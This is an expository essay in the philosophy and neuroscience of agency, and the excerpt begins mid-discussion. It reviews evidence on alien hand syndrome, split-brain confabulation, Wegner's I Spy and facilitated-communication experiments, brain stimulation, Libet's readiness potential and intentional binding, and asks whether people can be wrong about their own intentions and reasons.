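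Wolpe and colleagues propose that the patients showed stronger binding because they had unreliable information about their own presses and so relied more on the tone. Researchers often treat stronger binding as a sign of a stronger sense of agency, but that would be a strange result here. The patients whose judgements varied most when there was no tone showed the largest shifts, which supports Wolpe and colleagues' proposal. But the shift was just as closely related to apraxia, a difficulty in performing purposeful movements, so it isn't specific to alien limb. The presses were also voluntary, like LX's willed movements. The two experiments show that patients can have poor information about the intentions they do have, but not that there is an intention behind the unwanted movements.

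Brain scans taken during those movements have given conflicting results. In a patient with parietal damage whom Jenkinson and colleagues discuss, Assal and others found activity only in the primary motor cortex when the fingers moved on their own, but across much of both hemispheres when the patient moved them on purpose. Schaefer, Heinze and Galazky (2010), in *Alien Hand Syndrome*, scanned a patient with corticobasal degeneration and found similar networks for both kinds of movement, with extra activity in the right inferior frontal gyrus when the movement was unwanted. The unwanted movement seems to have bypassed the usual planning in Assal's patient, but looks more like a planned movement in Schaefer's. However, the patients had different diseases, and activity in planning areas doesn't prove an intention, because these areas also help produce triggered movements.

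On the rival view, seeing or touching an object sets off a ready-made movement. Wolpe, Hezemans and Rowe (2020), in *Alien limb syndrome*, review several versions of this idea. In an influential one, the lateral premotor system responds to things outside the body, such as an apple on the table, while the medial system starts actions from within, for instance because someone is hungry. If the medial system is damaged, the lateral one makes the hand reach for the apple whether or not the person is hungry. Wolpe and colleagues note that this division is too simple, since the medial system also helps to produce actions prompted by outside events. They propose that the brain moves the body by predicting what a movement will feel like and then making the prediction come true. Medial regions normally set how much weight each prediction gets. When they fail to, the sight of an apple can produce a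 prediction of grasping it that is too strong to suppress.

A case Pacherie mentions gives this view some support. A patient who was asked to grip the examiner's fingers with his anarchic hand couldn't let go, however hard he tried. But he let go immediately in response to an outside cue, the examiner's order to do so.

Moro and colleagues tested what triggers VR's hand movements by moving ordinary and dangerous objects towards the hand, 133 times in all. The hand stayed still more often when the object was dangerous, such as a knife or a lit candle. It never grasped the sharp part of the knife or the broken glass, and it drew back from the flame. People avoid sharp edges and flames automatically, so this behaviour need not reflect a hidden intention, and Moro and colleagues suggest that it was an unconscious avoidance response. They also found that the hand was drawn to objects less often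 when VR watched it in a mirror. It is hard to see why a mirror would have this effect if she secretly wanted the objects.

The strongest evidence for a hidden intention may come from a patient of Feinberg's, also described in Pacherie's paper, who complained that his right hand moved before he intended it to. Perhaps his intention moved the hand before he was aware of it. Or perhaps an object triggered the movement, and he then formed a matching intention because he had seen the object or the hand moving.

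On the present evidence, a triggered routine is the better explanation for most anarchic movements. It explains why they depend so heavily on what is nearby. A hidden intention also has little to say about the floating arms of Pacella's three patients, which weren't after anything. If this is right, anarchic hand patients are mostly correct about themselves. The utilization patients are then the ones whose feelings may mislead them, because they accept a triggered action as their own and offer a reason for it. (They could still be right about the reason, if they really did take the glasses as a request.)

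### Evidence that would decide it

More case reports of the usual kind won't settle the question, because most of them depend on what patients say. Wolpe and colleagues note that some patients are aware of an unwanted movement from the start, while others don't notice until someone points it out. When Pacella's examiners disagreed with a patient about a symptom, they discussed it until everyone agreed. That is sensible in a clinic, but it means the examiners' record isn't independent of the patient's account.

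The cases are also few and varied. Anarchic hand is rare, partly because a stroke that paralyses the arm leaves no movements to observe. In the cases reviewed by Cardile and colleagues, the last assessment took place between two hours and two years after the stroke. *A Critical Review of Alien Limb-Related Phenomena* (2021) argues that the label "alien limb" is often misleading in degenerative disease, and proposes separating three groups of symptoms, which are floating and writhing, loss of agency or of awareness of the limb, and complex purposeful movements. A hidden intention might explain some of the purposeful movements even if it doesn't explain floating.

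A better test would change what the patient wants and keep the objects the same. Ward and colleagues' test rests on the idea that an intention to get something should disappear once the person has it. Suppose LX's hand takes biscuits from a supermarket trolley. If a wish for biscuits is responsible, the hand should leave them alone when she already has a packet in her bag, and it should not take the bleach. It should also search for biscuits that she knows are there but can't see. If the sight of a packet triggers the movement, the hand should take the biscuits whether or not she wants them, and probably the bleach too. None of the experiments described here varied the patient's wants in this way. Such a test would also depend much less on the patient's description, because the experimenter could count what the hand picked up.

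## Split-brain patients and the explanations they give

Nobody could be sure what caused LX's hand to take food out of a trolley. Experiments on split-brain patients largely avoid this problem, because the experimenters supply the cause themselves and know which half of the brain it reached. They can then ask the patient why he acted and compare his answer with the cause.

### Showing a picture to one hemisphere

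Surgeons cut the corpus callosum, usually as a last resort, to stop epileptic seizures from spreading between the two halves of the brain. Patients seem ordinary afterwards and report feeling unchanged. But in the 1960s the neuroscientist Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga showed that much of what reached one hemisphere no longer reached the other. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) gives an example from the psychologist Michael Miller. A patient who closes her eyes and holds a comb in her right hand can say what it is. If the comb is in her left hand, she can't, but when someone tells her to use it, she runs it through her hair. She can't name it because the left hand sends its signals to the right hemisphere, and in most people only the left hemisphere can produce speech, but she can still use it because the right hemisphere also controls the left hand's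 fingers.

Showing a picture or word to only one hemisphere takes more care, because each eye sends signals to both. The right hemisphere receives whatever lies to the left of the point a person is looking at, and the left hemisphere receives whatever lies to the right. In *A Divided Mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) seated their patient about a metre from a screen and asked him to look at a dot in the middle. A projector then showed a word on one side of the dot for 100 to 150 milliseconds, too briefly for him to turn his eyes to it.

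Researchers often write, as shorthand, that a hemisphere "sees" a picture or "chooses" a card, but they disagree about whether a separated hemisphere can really choose anything.

### The shovel and the chicken shed

In the most famous of these trials, a boy known as P.S. looked at the dot while two pictures appeared at once. A chicken's claw went to his left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right. He then had to pick related pictures from a set in front of him. His right hand pointed to a chicken, which went with the claw, and his left hand pointed to a shovel, which went with the snow.

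The experimenters then asked him why his left hand was pointing to the shovel. In Gazzaniga's account on The Planetary Society's website, he matched the claw to the chicken and added that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed". He didn't mention the snow. P.S.'s left hemisphere had information about the claw and about where both hands were pointing, and his answer made sense of that information.

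His answer about the shovel wasn't based on what had caused the choice. If the experimenters had shown his right hemisphere a heap of coal instead of snow, his left hand would probably still have pointed to the shovel, and he would presumably have said the same thing about the chicken shed.

In other trials, the experimenters flashed a written command to the right hemisphere alone. Gazzaniga reported that when the word was "walk", a patient stood up and started to leave. When asked where he was going, he said he was going to get a Coke. When the word was "laugh", a patient laughed and then explained that the experimenters had an amusing way of making a living.

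The answer about the Coke is hard to assess because, as Moran's distinction between discovering and deciding suggests, someone can answer "Where are you going?" by making up his mind on the spot. If the patient then went and got a Coke, his answer correctly explained the rest of his walk, but not why he stood up. The laughing patient couldn't have been deciding what to do when he explained his laugh, because it was already over.

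### Gazzaniga's interpreter

Gazzaniga concluded from cases like these that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a mechanism that looks for explanations of events, including the person's own actions. In *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998), he writes that P.S.'s left hemisphere "really did not know" why the hand was pointing, yet produced an explanation "quick as a flash". He believes that everyone has an interpreter. He sees the brain as a collection of specialised parts and thinks the interpreter may be what makes people feel that they are a unified person.

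Gazzaniga supports this with a guessing game. A light appears at the top of a screen 80% of the time and at the bottom the rest of the time, in random order, and people guess where it will appear next. Someone who always guesses "top" will be right 80% of the time, but most people look for a pattern. If they guess "top" on 80% of trials and "bottom" on the other 20%, they will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them, which is the success rate Gazzaniga reports. A split-brain patient's right hemisphere sticks with "top", as rats tend to. The left hemisphere looks for a pattern, and when the experimenter asks the patient to explain the guesses, the patient offers a theory. This is decent evidence that the left hemisphere tends to look for order. But seeing a false pattern in the lights is a different mistake from giving a false reason for one's own action.

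In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) describe a more recent case, TJ, a 52-year-old woman whom they tested nearly three years after her operation. They asked her to copy patterns using coloured cubes. With her right hand she couldn't even arrange four cubes into a square, and after some effort she claimed something was wrong with her vision. She then switched to her left hand and quickly built five of the six patterns correctly. Bekir and colleagues suggest that the interpreter may have produced her explanation, though they call the observation anecdotal. The explanation was false but plausible, since a friend watching her struggle might also have suspected her eyes.

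### What the right hemisphere wanted

P.S. was wrong about why he chose the shovel only if there was a reason for the choice. His left hand might have gone to it by simple association, with no more purpose than when VR's hand grabbed her lunch. LeDoux and colleagues investigated whether P.S.'s right hemisphere had preferences and goals of its own.

P.S.'s right hemisphere couldn't produce speech, but it could understand written words and spell answers with Scrabble letters. The examiner asked each question aloud with the key words missing, then flashed those words to the right hemisphere. When the examiner asked "Who blank?" and flashed "are you?", P.S. spelled "Paul", using mainly his left hand. He spelled "Liz" for his favourite girl and "car" for his favourite hobby. He couldn't say aloud what any of the flashed words were, so his left hemisphere apparently had no access to them.

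When he was asked in this way what job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race". Shortly after the session, he answered the same kind of question aloud: "Oh, be a draftsman, I guess."

The team also asked P.S. to rate 16 words from good to bad by pointing to a number on a seven-point scale. The right hemisphere's ratings were consistently more negative than the left's. About a month later he rated 16 words of personal significance on a five-point scale from "like very much" to "dislike very much". The two hemispheres gave the same rating to 12 of them and differed by more than one point on only one, "dope". P.S. had been difficult to manage on the day of the first test, when the hemispheres disagreed, but was calm and pleasant on the day of the second.

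LeDoux and colleagues conclude that each hemisphere had its own sense of self and its own way of valuing things. The spelled answers are impressive, because P.S. could have produced any word. But the evidence that the two halves wanted different things is weaker. On the second test the right hemisphere rated "drafting" one point more favourably than the left did, so it seems not to have disliked the left's choice of career. Many teenage boys with intact brains would give both answers about jobs within a week. One hemisphere's bad mood on a single day is also hard to interpret.

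Observers can also read too much unity into a patient's behaviour. Gazzaniga and a colleague, Alan Kingstone, flashed "bow" to one of a patient's hemispheres and "arrow" to the other, then asked him to draw what he saw. He drew a bow and arrow, and the experimenters at first thought his brain had combined the two words. Then they tried "sky" and "scraper", and he drew a sky above a comb-like scraper. One hemisphere had drawn its word, and the other had then taken control of the same hand and added its own, so the words were combined only on the paper. When both "fire" and "arm" went to the right hemisphere, the left hand drew a rifle, so a single hemisphere could combine two words.

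Anyone who saw only the first drawing would have said that the patient intended to draw a bow and arrow. If the patient had looked at it and said the same, his explanation would have fitted the drawing perfectly but still been wrong, because no single intention had guided the whole drawing.

### One agent or two

Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, challenged the textbook picture with two patients, DDC and DDV, whose operations had taken place many years earlier. Jarrett (2017), in *Looks like we’re going to have to re-write the textbooks*, describes their five similar experiments, in which the patients located or identified shapes and pictures on either side of a screen, or compared one side with the other. Like earlier patients, they were poor at comparing the two sides. But they could respond to things on either side well above chance, with either hand or in speech.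 This was also true when they were highly confident, which suggests that they weren't merely guessing.

Pinto and colleagues conclude that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious agent. In *Split-Brain*, de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) compare this possibility to watching a film whose sound and picture are out of sync. According to Neuroskeptic, in *Split Brain, Undivided Consciousness?*, DDC and DDV also said that they felt in control of their whole bodies and that their sense of unity hadn't changed since surgery. Neuroskeptic advises treating these statements with caution. That seems right, since an interpreter in the left hemisphere would lead a patient to say the same thing.

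Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, replied that two separate streams of consciousness could produce the same results by "cross-cueing", in which one hemisphere picks up signals that the other gives through the body. Tiny eye or face movements might be enough to show where a picture was. In a 1971 study, a patient, L.B., could name any number from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but took longer for larger numbers. He admitted that he counted silently until one "stood out". So a correct spoken answer doesn't prove that the speaking hemisphere received the picture.

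Response times could reveal cross-cueing, but Pinto and colleagues didn't report them for their spoken tests. They did report that patients located things about equally fast with either hand, and argued in a rejoinder that cross-cueing would be slower. Volz and colleagues answered that the patients had had years to practise it.

Bekir and colleagues, who include Gazzaniga, have since tested three new patients whose corpus callosum was completely cut and one, BT, whose surgeon left a small part of it in place. In one test, the experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient then indicated the spot or the matching spot on the other hand.

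| Patient | Time since surgery | Correct on the same hand | Correct on the other hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| NR (complete cut) | 6 months | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ (complete cut) | 34 months | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ (complete cut) | 26 months | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| BT (about 1 cm spared) | 70 months at first test | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Guessing would be right 20 to 25% of the time, so the patients with a complete cut did no better than chance across hands. Some of these numbers are very small, but TJ's are hard to dismiss. The results support the older view, at least for the first few years after surgery. They don't show that Pinto's results were wrong, because DDC and DDV had had much longer to adapt.

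de Haan and colleagues, a group that includes both Pinto and Volz, agree that the evidence can't yet settle whether a split-brain patient is one conscious agent or two. They suggest asking a patient to pick one of four options and signal the choice by imagining something particular, while a scanner reads each hemisphere separately. If the two hemispheres kept making unrelated choices, it would be hard to maintain that there was only one agent.

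The kind of mistake P.S. made depends on whether he was one agent or two. If he was one, he chose the shovel because of the snow and then gave the wrong reason for his own choice, much as Roberto did with the stockings. If he was two, the agent that spoke was guessing from the outside at why the other had chosen the shovel, as Ruth's friend had to guess about Ruth. It first got "did I do this?" wrong, by treating the other agent's choice as its own, and that made a wrong answer to "why?" almost inevitable.

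Gazzaniga defends two streams of consciousness, but he also uses P.S. to show how people explain their own behaviour. This lesson would be easier to draw if P.S. were a single agent. On the two-agent view, the trial shows that a speaker can adopt someone else's action and give a reason for it, whereas VR complained that her left hand was stealing. The trial is less informative about whether Ruth can be wrong about her own intention.

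### From P.S. to everyone else

The command trials work only if the patient's right hemisphere can read, and few right hemispheres can. Gazzaniga acknowledges in Scientific American that his first three patients were unusual, and that most people's right hemispheres can't handle even rudimentary language. TJ made only 4 of 12 hand gestures correctly with her left hand when she heard the instructions, but all 9 when she could copy the experimenter. Thirteen years after his operation, another patient, J.W., began to speak about things shown to his right hemisphere, so even one person's results may change with time.

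P.S. was exceptional even among these patients. At about age two he had severe convulsions that started in the left temporal lobe, and early damage of that kind can lead the right hemisphere to take on more language than usual. LeDoux and colleagues warn that his case shows what can exist, which is not necessarily what normally exists. The shovel trial is less open to this objection than the command trials because it requires only matching pictures.

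A more serious difficulty is that surgery had cut the route by which P.S.'s left hemisphere would normally have learned about the snow. When someone with an intact brain sees a snow scene and picks a shovel, information about the snow can reach the parts of the brain that produce speech. P.S.'s mistake shows what happens when it can't. People may guess when they are cut off from the facts, but it doesn't follow that they also guess when they have the facts.

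Recent work suggests the route is very robust. For *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025), Santander, Bekir and colleagues scanned the brains of six patients. The surgeon of one of them, BT, had meant to cut the whole corpus callosum but stopped when an artery became congested, leaving about a centimetre at the back. The two sides of BT's brain were as well synchronised as in a healthy person, though the team had expected them to share some visual information and little else. They also found no sign of disconnection in his behaviour, even in touch, which researchers had thought depended on fibres further forward. Only the patients with a complete cut showed widespread disruption.

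BT's brain may have reorganised itself in the six years after surgery, and nobody tested him early enough to know. Nobody asked him to explain his choices during the tests, either. Even so, if a centimetre of fibres is enough to keep the hemispheres integrated, the state P.S. was in must be very rare in people who haven't had surgery.

Gazzaniga could reply that information can also fail to reach speech in a healthy brain, where plenty of processing never becomes conscious. The part of a shopper's brain that produces speech may have no more access to the effect of position on her choice than P.S.'s had to the snow. That may well be true, but the evidence for it has to come from people with intact brains, as in Nisbett and Wilson's stockings study and in experiments on choice blindness, where people defend choices they didn't make. The split-brain cases show that someone can give a fluent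 and plausible explanation without access to the cause, but not how often this happens in other people.

The split-brain studies don't show how often patients make up reasons for their actions. Gazzaniga says that the interpreter is "always trying to explain our actions", but nobody seems to have published a count of how often patients gave a reason and how often they said "I don't know". Jarrett notes that the evidence in the original studies was mostly descriptive. Pinto, de Haan and Lamme, in a review summarised by Bownds (2017) in *The split brain revisited*, list confabulation after left-hand actions as one of five hallmarks of the syndrome. They argue that each hallmark either also occurs in healthy adults or is missing in some patients.

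Patients don't seem to invent an explanation every time. When the word "Texas" appeared on the left, a patient called Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, and de Haan and colleagues say that his comments showed no insight into why. He may have given a wrong reason or none at all. Patients who can't name a picture on their left often say that they saw nothing, and TJ insisted that she felt nothing when an object was in her left hand. These denials may be mistaken, but they don't offer a reason for anything. Perhaps patients invent explanations mainly when they can see that they have done something and someone is waiting to hear why.

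It is also unclear how sincere the explanations are. P.S. may have felt sure that he had chosen the shovel for the chicken shed. Or, like Swati with her stockings, he may have thought he was being asked for a good reason to pick a shovel, and given one. When L.B. was guessing numbers, he could describe how he arrived at them. Experimenters could similarly ask future patients whether they remember choosing the shovel for the reason they give or are working it out now.

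## Experiments that create or remove the feeling of willing

People with intact brains still have the connection that P.S. had lost, so an experimenter must find another way to mislead them about their part in an action. Wegner and Wheatley used a computer mouse, a picture of toys and an accomplice.

### A stop that someone else made

Fifty-one students took part in their I Spy experiment. Each sat across a small table from someone who seemed to be another student but was working for the experimenters. The two of them rested their fingertips on a square board fixed to a computer mouse and moved it in slow circles, which moved a cursor over a picture of about 50 small toys. Every 30 seconds or so, the student heard music through headphones, the signal to stop the cursor. She then rated how much she had intended that stop by marking a line that ran from "I allowed the stop to happen" (0%) to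 "I intended to make the stop" (100%).

The student also heard a word on each trial, supposedly as a distraction. The accomplice pretended to hear different words but heard only instructions. On most trials the accomplice let the student stop wherever she liked. On four trials the instructions named a toy and gave a countdown, and the accomplice stopped the cursor on that toy when the countdown ended. The student heard the toy's name 30 seconds before one forced stop, 5 seconds before another, 1 second before a third and 1 second after the other.

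On Wegner and Wheatley's theory, hearing "swan" should make a student feel that she meant to stop on the swan, but only if she heard it shortly before the stop. The ratings followed this pattern. Shepherd (2015) reports in *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* that the average rating was 44% when the word came 30 seconds before the stop and 60% when it came 5 seconds before. It remained high at 1 second before and fell when the word came after the stop. Overall, students rated the forced stops as 52% intended and their free stops as 56%.

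Wegner and Wheatley also checked whether the students had helped steer towards the toys. On free trials, students stopped an average of 7.60 cm from a toy they had just heard named. When the word referred to something that wasn't in the picture, the average distance between a stop and a toy was 7.83 cm, which is not significantly different. Wegner and Wheatley concluded that the students had felt they intended a movement that someone else had made.

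This is a lot to conclude from rather little data. Wegner and Wheatley dropped the trials in which the accomplice couldn't force the stop because the cursor was too far from the toy. That left between 27 and 40 usable ratings at each of the four times, and only eight students gave usable ratings at all four. The rise and fall in the ratings was statistically significant, but not by much (F(1, 47) = 5.00, p ≈ 0.03).

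The analysis also assumed that the missing ratings were missing at random, which is doubtful. The accomplice could presumably reach the swan more easily when the student was already heading that way or didn't resist, so the remaining trials may be the ones in which the student helped most. The check on free stops doesn't rule this out. Students said afterwards that they had often searched the picture for the toy they heard named. A student looking for the swan might have let the cursor go there more readily, even if she wouldn't have moved it there herself.

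### What a rating of 52% means

Nahmias objects that a rise from about 45% to about 60% doesn't show that any student felt she had made the stop intentionally. A mark near the middle of the line could also mean "I'm not sure" or "we both did it". The ratings of the free stops support this objection, because they averaged only 56% when they should have been close to 100%, since the students really did make those stops. Either it is very hard to tell who is doing what when two people share a mouse, or the scale is a poor measure of intention.

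Reimer (2020), in *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis*, points out that the students were taking part in a joint action. They may have understood the question as asking how much their own hand had contributed to the movement, in which case "about half" is a sensible answer. On this reading, a student who gave too high a rating was overestimating the effect of her push, not reporting a feeling that a thought had caused an action.

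Wegner once made this kind of mistake while working the joystick of a game machine in a toy shop. He believed he was controlling a monkey on the screen until he realised that he was watching a demonstration. He took this as a real-life example of illusory will. Critics whom Reimer cites reply that Wegner really was moving the joystick and was mistaken only about what it did.

Reimer's reading explains the overall average well, but it doesn't by itself explain why the timing of the word mattered. If the timing effect is real, it suggests that a well-timed thought can sway someone's judgement about who did what when she has little other evidence. That is a much weaker result than creating the experience of will from nothing.

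### Related experiments

Surprisingly, nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the well-known I Spy experiment, though there are several related experiments. In a study by Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman that Shepherd describes, participants wore a smock and faced a mirror with their arms at their sides. Behind them stood an accomplice whose gloved hands came through the armholes and moved. Some participants heard an instruction, such as to wave hello, as the hands carried it out. They rated their control over the arms at 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.05 for people who heard nothing.

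The instructions made a difference, but both groups mostly felt that they did not control the arms. Nahmias suggests this was because they had no sensation of moving. He proposes a harder test in which experimenters numb people's arms, secretly restrain them, and have someone else's arms carry out the commands. He expects that people would then say they had moved, though perhaps only because they couldn't think who else had done it. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, a 2026 review, likewise concludes that inference alone does not easily explain how the sense of agency changes when signals from the body matter most.

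Experimenters have also tried planting the thought without the person noticing. In *Unconscious modulation of the conscious experience of voluntary control* (2007), Linser and Goschke report that people overestimated their control over an image they couldn't influence if a preview of it had flashed up just before they acted, whether or not they consciously saw the preview. This result now seems doubtful, because when other researchers adjusted the previews to each person's eyesight in advance, only visible ones affected felt control. In a second experiment with pictures, even visible previews had no effect.

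A different use of hidden cues seems more promising. *From action intentions to action effects* describes an experiment by Wenke and colleagues in which people pressed a left or right key according to an arrow on the screen. Before it, another arrow appeared too briefly to notice. This hidden arrow changed how much control people felt, although it gave them no information about what their key press would do. It changed only how smoothly they selected the action, so people may judge their control partly by how easy it was to choose.

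Magicians create a similar illusion. Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *The apparent action causation*, asked 60 people to cut a deck of cards wherever they liked. The experimenter laid one pile across the other, distracted the participant by asking for their name, and then pointed to "their" card. Half of the participants got the card they had cut to, and the other half got the card that had been on top of the deck from the start. Only two of those 30 worked this out. The two groups reported about the same control over which card they got, averaging 47 out of 100, and the data favoured no difference over some difference by nearly four to one.

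But nobody can choose a particular card by cutting a face-down deck, so it is unclear how much control the participants who got their own card had. Pailhès and Kuhn's participants also knew that they had cut the cards but, like Wegner with his joystick, were wrong about what their action had caused.

### Crediting a partner with one's own answers

Facilitated communication is a discredited technique for helping people who can't speak, including some with autism or cerebral palsy, to communicate. A helper, called a facilitator, supports the client's hand at a keyboard, and even clients who have never spoken sometimes appear to type sentences. Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow, in *Clever Hands*, describe a test in which researchers played different questions to the facilitator and the client through headphones. The typed answers matched the questions the facilitators heard. Yet hundreds of facilitators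 have reported a strong impression that the words came from the client, and they were probably not all lying.

To reproduce this error, Wegner and colleagues asked 19 students to act as facilitators. Each student put two fingers on keys marked "yes" and "no", and an accomplice rested two fingers on top of them. The experimenter described facilitated communication as if it worked, and asked the student to sense the partner's tiny muscle movements and press whichever key the partner wanted. The student and the accomplice both wore headphones, but only the student heard any questions.

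The students correctly answered 87% of the easy questions, such as whether there are 15 months in a year. They credited the partner with 36% of the influence on the answers. (Wegner and Wheatley's earlier summary of the research gives 37%.) All 19 students thought the partner had some influence, and six thought the partner had influenced the answers more than they themselves had.

The correct answers probably came from the students' own knowledge, which is hard to keep out of their answers. When Wegner and colleagues asked 64 other students to answer "yes" or "no" at random, they got 82% of the easy questions right and 54% of the hard ones. In a further experiment, students competing for a $50 prize for the most random answers still got 64% right, though they thought they had got 52%, close to what random answering would produce.

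This error is partly about why a person acted, though it is usually classed as an error about whether they acted. A student in the facilitator's role knew that she was pressing the key. She was wrong about why she pressed that key and not the other one, because she partly credited a twitch in her partner's finger for a choice that came from her own knowledge. The shopper who credits the colour of the stockings makes a similar mistake.

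The students may have been partly right to credit the partner. Those who assumed that the partner knew the answers got more of them right (a correlation of 0.61), perhaps because they were asking themselves what the partner would say. If so, thinking about the partner influenced their answers, even though the partner did nothing.

The students who said they could feel the partner's movements are harder to explain away. They gave the partner more credit (correlation 0.74), as did those who believed that facilitated communication works (0.80). The experimenters asked about this belief only afterwards, so the experience may have caused the belief rather than the reverse. Correlations from 19 people are also imprecise. Still, the amount of credit was not clearly related to how many answers a student got right (−0.16), which suggests that producing an answer and deciding whose it was are separate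 processes.

### Movements and urges produced by stimulation

Researchers can cause a movement by stimulating the brain, without persuading the person to move. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield electrically stimulated the motor cortex of conscious patients during surgery. Wegner recounts in *The mind's best trick* that the movements could look complex and voluntary, but patients tended to say that they hadn't done them and that Penfield had "pulled it out" of them.

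Brasil-Neto and colleagues (1992) got a different result using magnetic pulses from outside the skull. People heard a click and chose which index finger to move. A pulse over one side of the motor cortex made them favour the finger on the opposite side of the body, particularly when they responded quickly. They still felt that they were choosing freely, though Wegner and Wheatley acknowledge that the researchers didn't describe in detail how they assessed this feeling.

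Stimulating brain areas involved in planning can produce a feeling of willing without the movement. Fried and colleagues reported such urges in 1991 after stimulating the supplementary motor area. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* notes that stimulating this area can also produce movements that patients regard as their own. Desmurget's seven surgical patients, discussed with the comparator model, showed the clearest separation between felt intention and movement.

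| What the researchers stimulated | What the body did | What people felt | Were they wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor cortex, by current (Penfield) | Moved | That someone else had caused it | No |
| Motor cortex, by magnetic pulse (Brasil-Neto) | Moved one finger | That they chose the finger freely | They missed one cause of their choice |
| Supplementary motor area (Fried) | Stayed still | An urge to move | Probably not |
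| Lower parietal lobe, weaker current (Desmurget) | Stayed still | An intention to move | Probably not |
| Lower parietal lobe, stronger current (Desmurget) | Stayed still | That they had moved | Yes |
| Dorsal premotor cortex (Desmurget) | Moved | Nothing | Yes, about moving |

Most of these results don't show that the feeling of intention is unreliable, although researchers often cite them as evidence that it is. A current that makes a patient feel that she intends to move her arm may do so by giving her that intention. Her feeling would then be accurate, even though the current caused the intention and she didn't move. The patients who moved without feeling it were wrong about their bodies, but there is no sign that they had intended to move. To find a mismatch between feeling and intention, researchers would need a way to identify the intention that doesn't rely on either the patient's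 report or the movement.

Brasil-Neto's participants come closest to making the kind of error that is relevant to felt reasons. They knew which finger they had moved, but not that the pulse had affected their choice. However, they had no particular reason to prefer either finger, and Brasil-Neto and colleagues don't seem to have asked them why they chose the one they did.

### The half-second before a movement

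Libet's experiment concerns when people become aware of an intention, not whether they have one. He asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it and to note the time on a clock when they first felt the urge. Meanwhile, he recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in electrical activity at the scalp that usually precedes voluntary movements.

The readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, and people reported feeling the urge to move about 200 milliseconds before it. On Libet's interpretation, the brain had been preparing the action for about 350 milliseconds before the person knew.

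Schurger and colleagues (2012), whose reply Shepherd quotes, think the early part of the potential may not be preparation. Brain activity drifts up and down at random. Someone with a weak inclination to move at some point, but no reason to pick a particular moment, will tend to move when an upward drift carries the activity over a threshold. Researchers line up their recordings by the moment of movement and average them, so they mostly catch upward drifts. The average then shows a steady build-up, even though a very similar drift at another time might not have led to movement.

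On this account, the decision is the crossing of the threshold, which happens at about the time people say they felt the urge. Schurger and colleagues write that the brain makes "a reasonably accurate estimate" of when it decided. If they are right, Libet's experiment is evidence that the feeling of the urge can be trusted, at least about timing.

Jo and colleagues tested an expert meditator who could notice an urge to flex and then wait. The readiness potential appeared before the urge as usual, but the meditator held off flexing for up to three seconds. Shepherd suggests that the potential may therefore lead to an urge that a person can follow or reject. However, this was one unusual person, and it would help to repeat the test with people who don't meditate.

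Brain scans have found much earlier signals. In an experiment by Soon and colleagues, activity up to four seconds before a decision predicted whether people would add or subtract two numbers, but with only 59.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Shepherd replies that such a signal may reflect an unsurprising early leaning towards one option.

Researchers still disagree about what the readiness potential reflects, and noise may not fully explain it. Shepherd judges that nothing in this research shows consciousness to be irrelevant to decisions, and that seems right. Even if Libet's interpretation were correct, his participants would have learned of their intention late, but they weren't mistaken about what it was, since they felt that they were about to flex a wrist and then flexed it. His experiment also can't show whether people know their reasons, because he gave them no reason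 to flex at one moment rather than another.

### Judging the time between a press and a tone

Ratings of control depend on how people understand the question, as the students in I Spy showed. Intentional binding is popular partly because it avoids asking about control. People judge only the times of a voluntary action and its effect, and researchers calculate whether the two seemed closer together than they were.

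Lush, Roseboom and colleagues, in *Intentional binding as Bayesian cue combination*, describe a typical procedure. A dot travels round a clock face about once every two and a half seconds. Participants press a key when they like, and afterwards move the dot back to where it was at the moment of the event they are judging. There are four kinds of trial, with 40 of each:

- The participant presses the key, nothing follows, and she judges when she pressed it.
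- She hears a tone without pressing anything and judges when it came.
- She presses the key, a tone follows 250 milliseconds later, and she judges when she pressed.
- She presses the key, the tone follows, and she judges when the tone came.

Suppose a participant judges a press on its own to be 10 milliseconds earlier than it happened, but judges a press followed by a tone to be 15 milliseconds later than it happened. The judged time of the press has shifted 25 milliseconds towards the tone. If she judges a tone on its own to be 5 milliseconds late, and a tone she caused to be 40 milliseconds early, the judged time of the tone has shifted 45 milliseconds towards the press. The total binding is the sum of the two shifts, 70 milliseconds.

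In 2002, Haggard and colleagues discovered binding, in which a voluntary movement and the tone it causes seem closer together in time than they were. *The psychology of volition* reports that the effect reversed when a magnetic pulse made the finger move, so that the twitch and the tone seemed further apart instead. Many researchers therefore took binding to be a measure of intention. But a person whose finger is made to twitch may also not believe that the twitch caused the tone, so the two conditions may differ in that belief as well as in intention.

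Believing that one event caused another may be enough to produce some binding. Lush and colleagues point out that people who merely watch two events also judge them as closer together in time if they think one caused the other. In 2019, Suzuki and colleagues reported the usual binding effect without any intentional action, which would make binding useless as a measure of agency.

Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, suspected that the mixture of short and long intervals in that experiment could have distorted its results, because people who judge such a mixture tend to pull all their estimates towards the average. When they presented the intervals in separate blocks, they found more compression when people acted than when they didn't. This fits Lush and colleagues' view that acting intentionally adds to the binding that a causal link produces anyway. The result isn't conclusive,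 because someone who presses a key also knows when the press is coming, which could affect her timing whether or not she feels in control.

The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. Lush and colleagues propose that people expect a press and its tone to come at almost the same time, and so combine their estimates of the two, giving more weight to the more precise one. If a participant's sense of when she pressed is three times as precise as her sense of when the tone came, her estimate of the tone's timing should shift about three times as far as her estimate of the press's.

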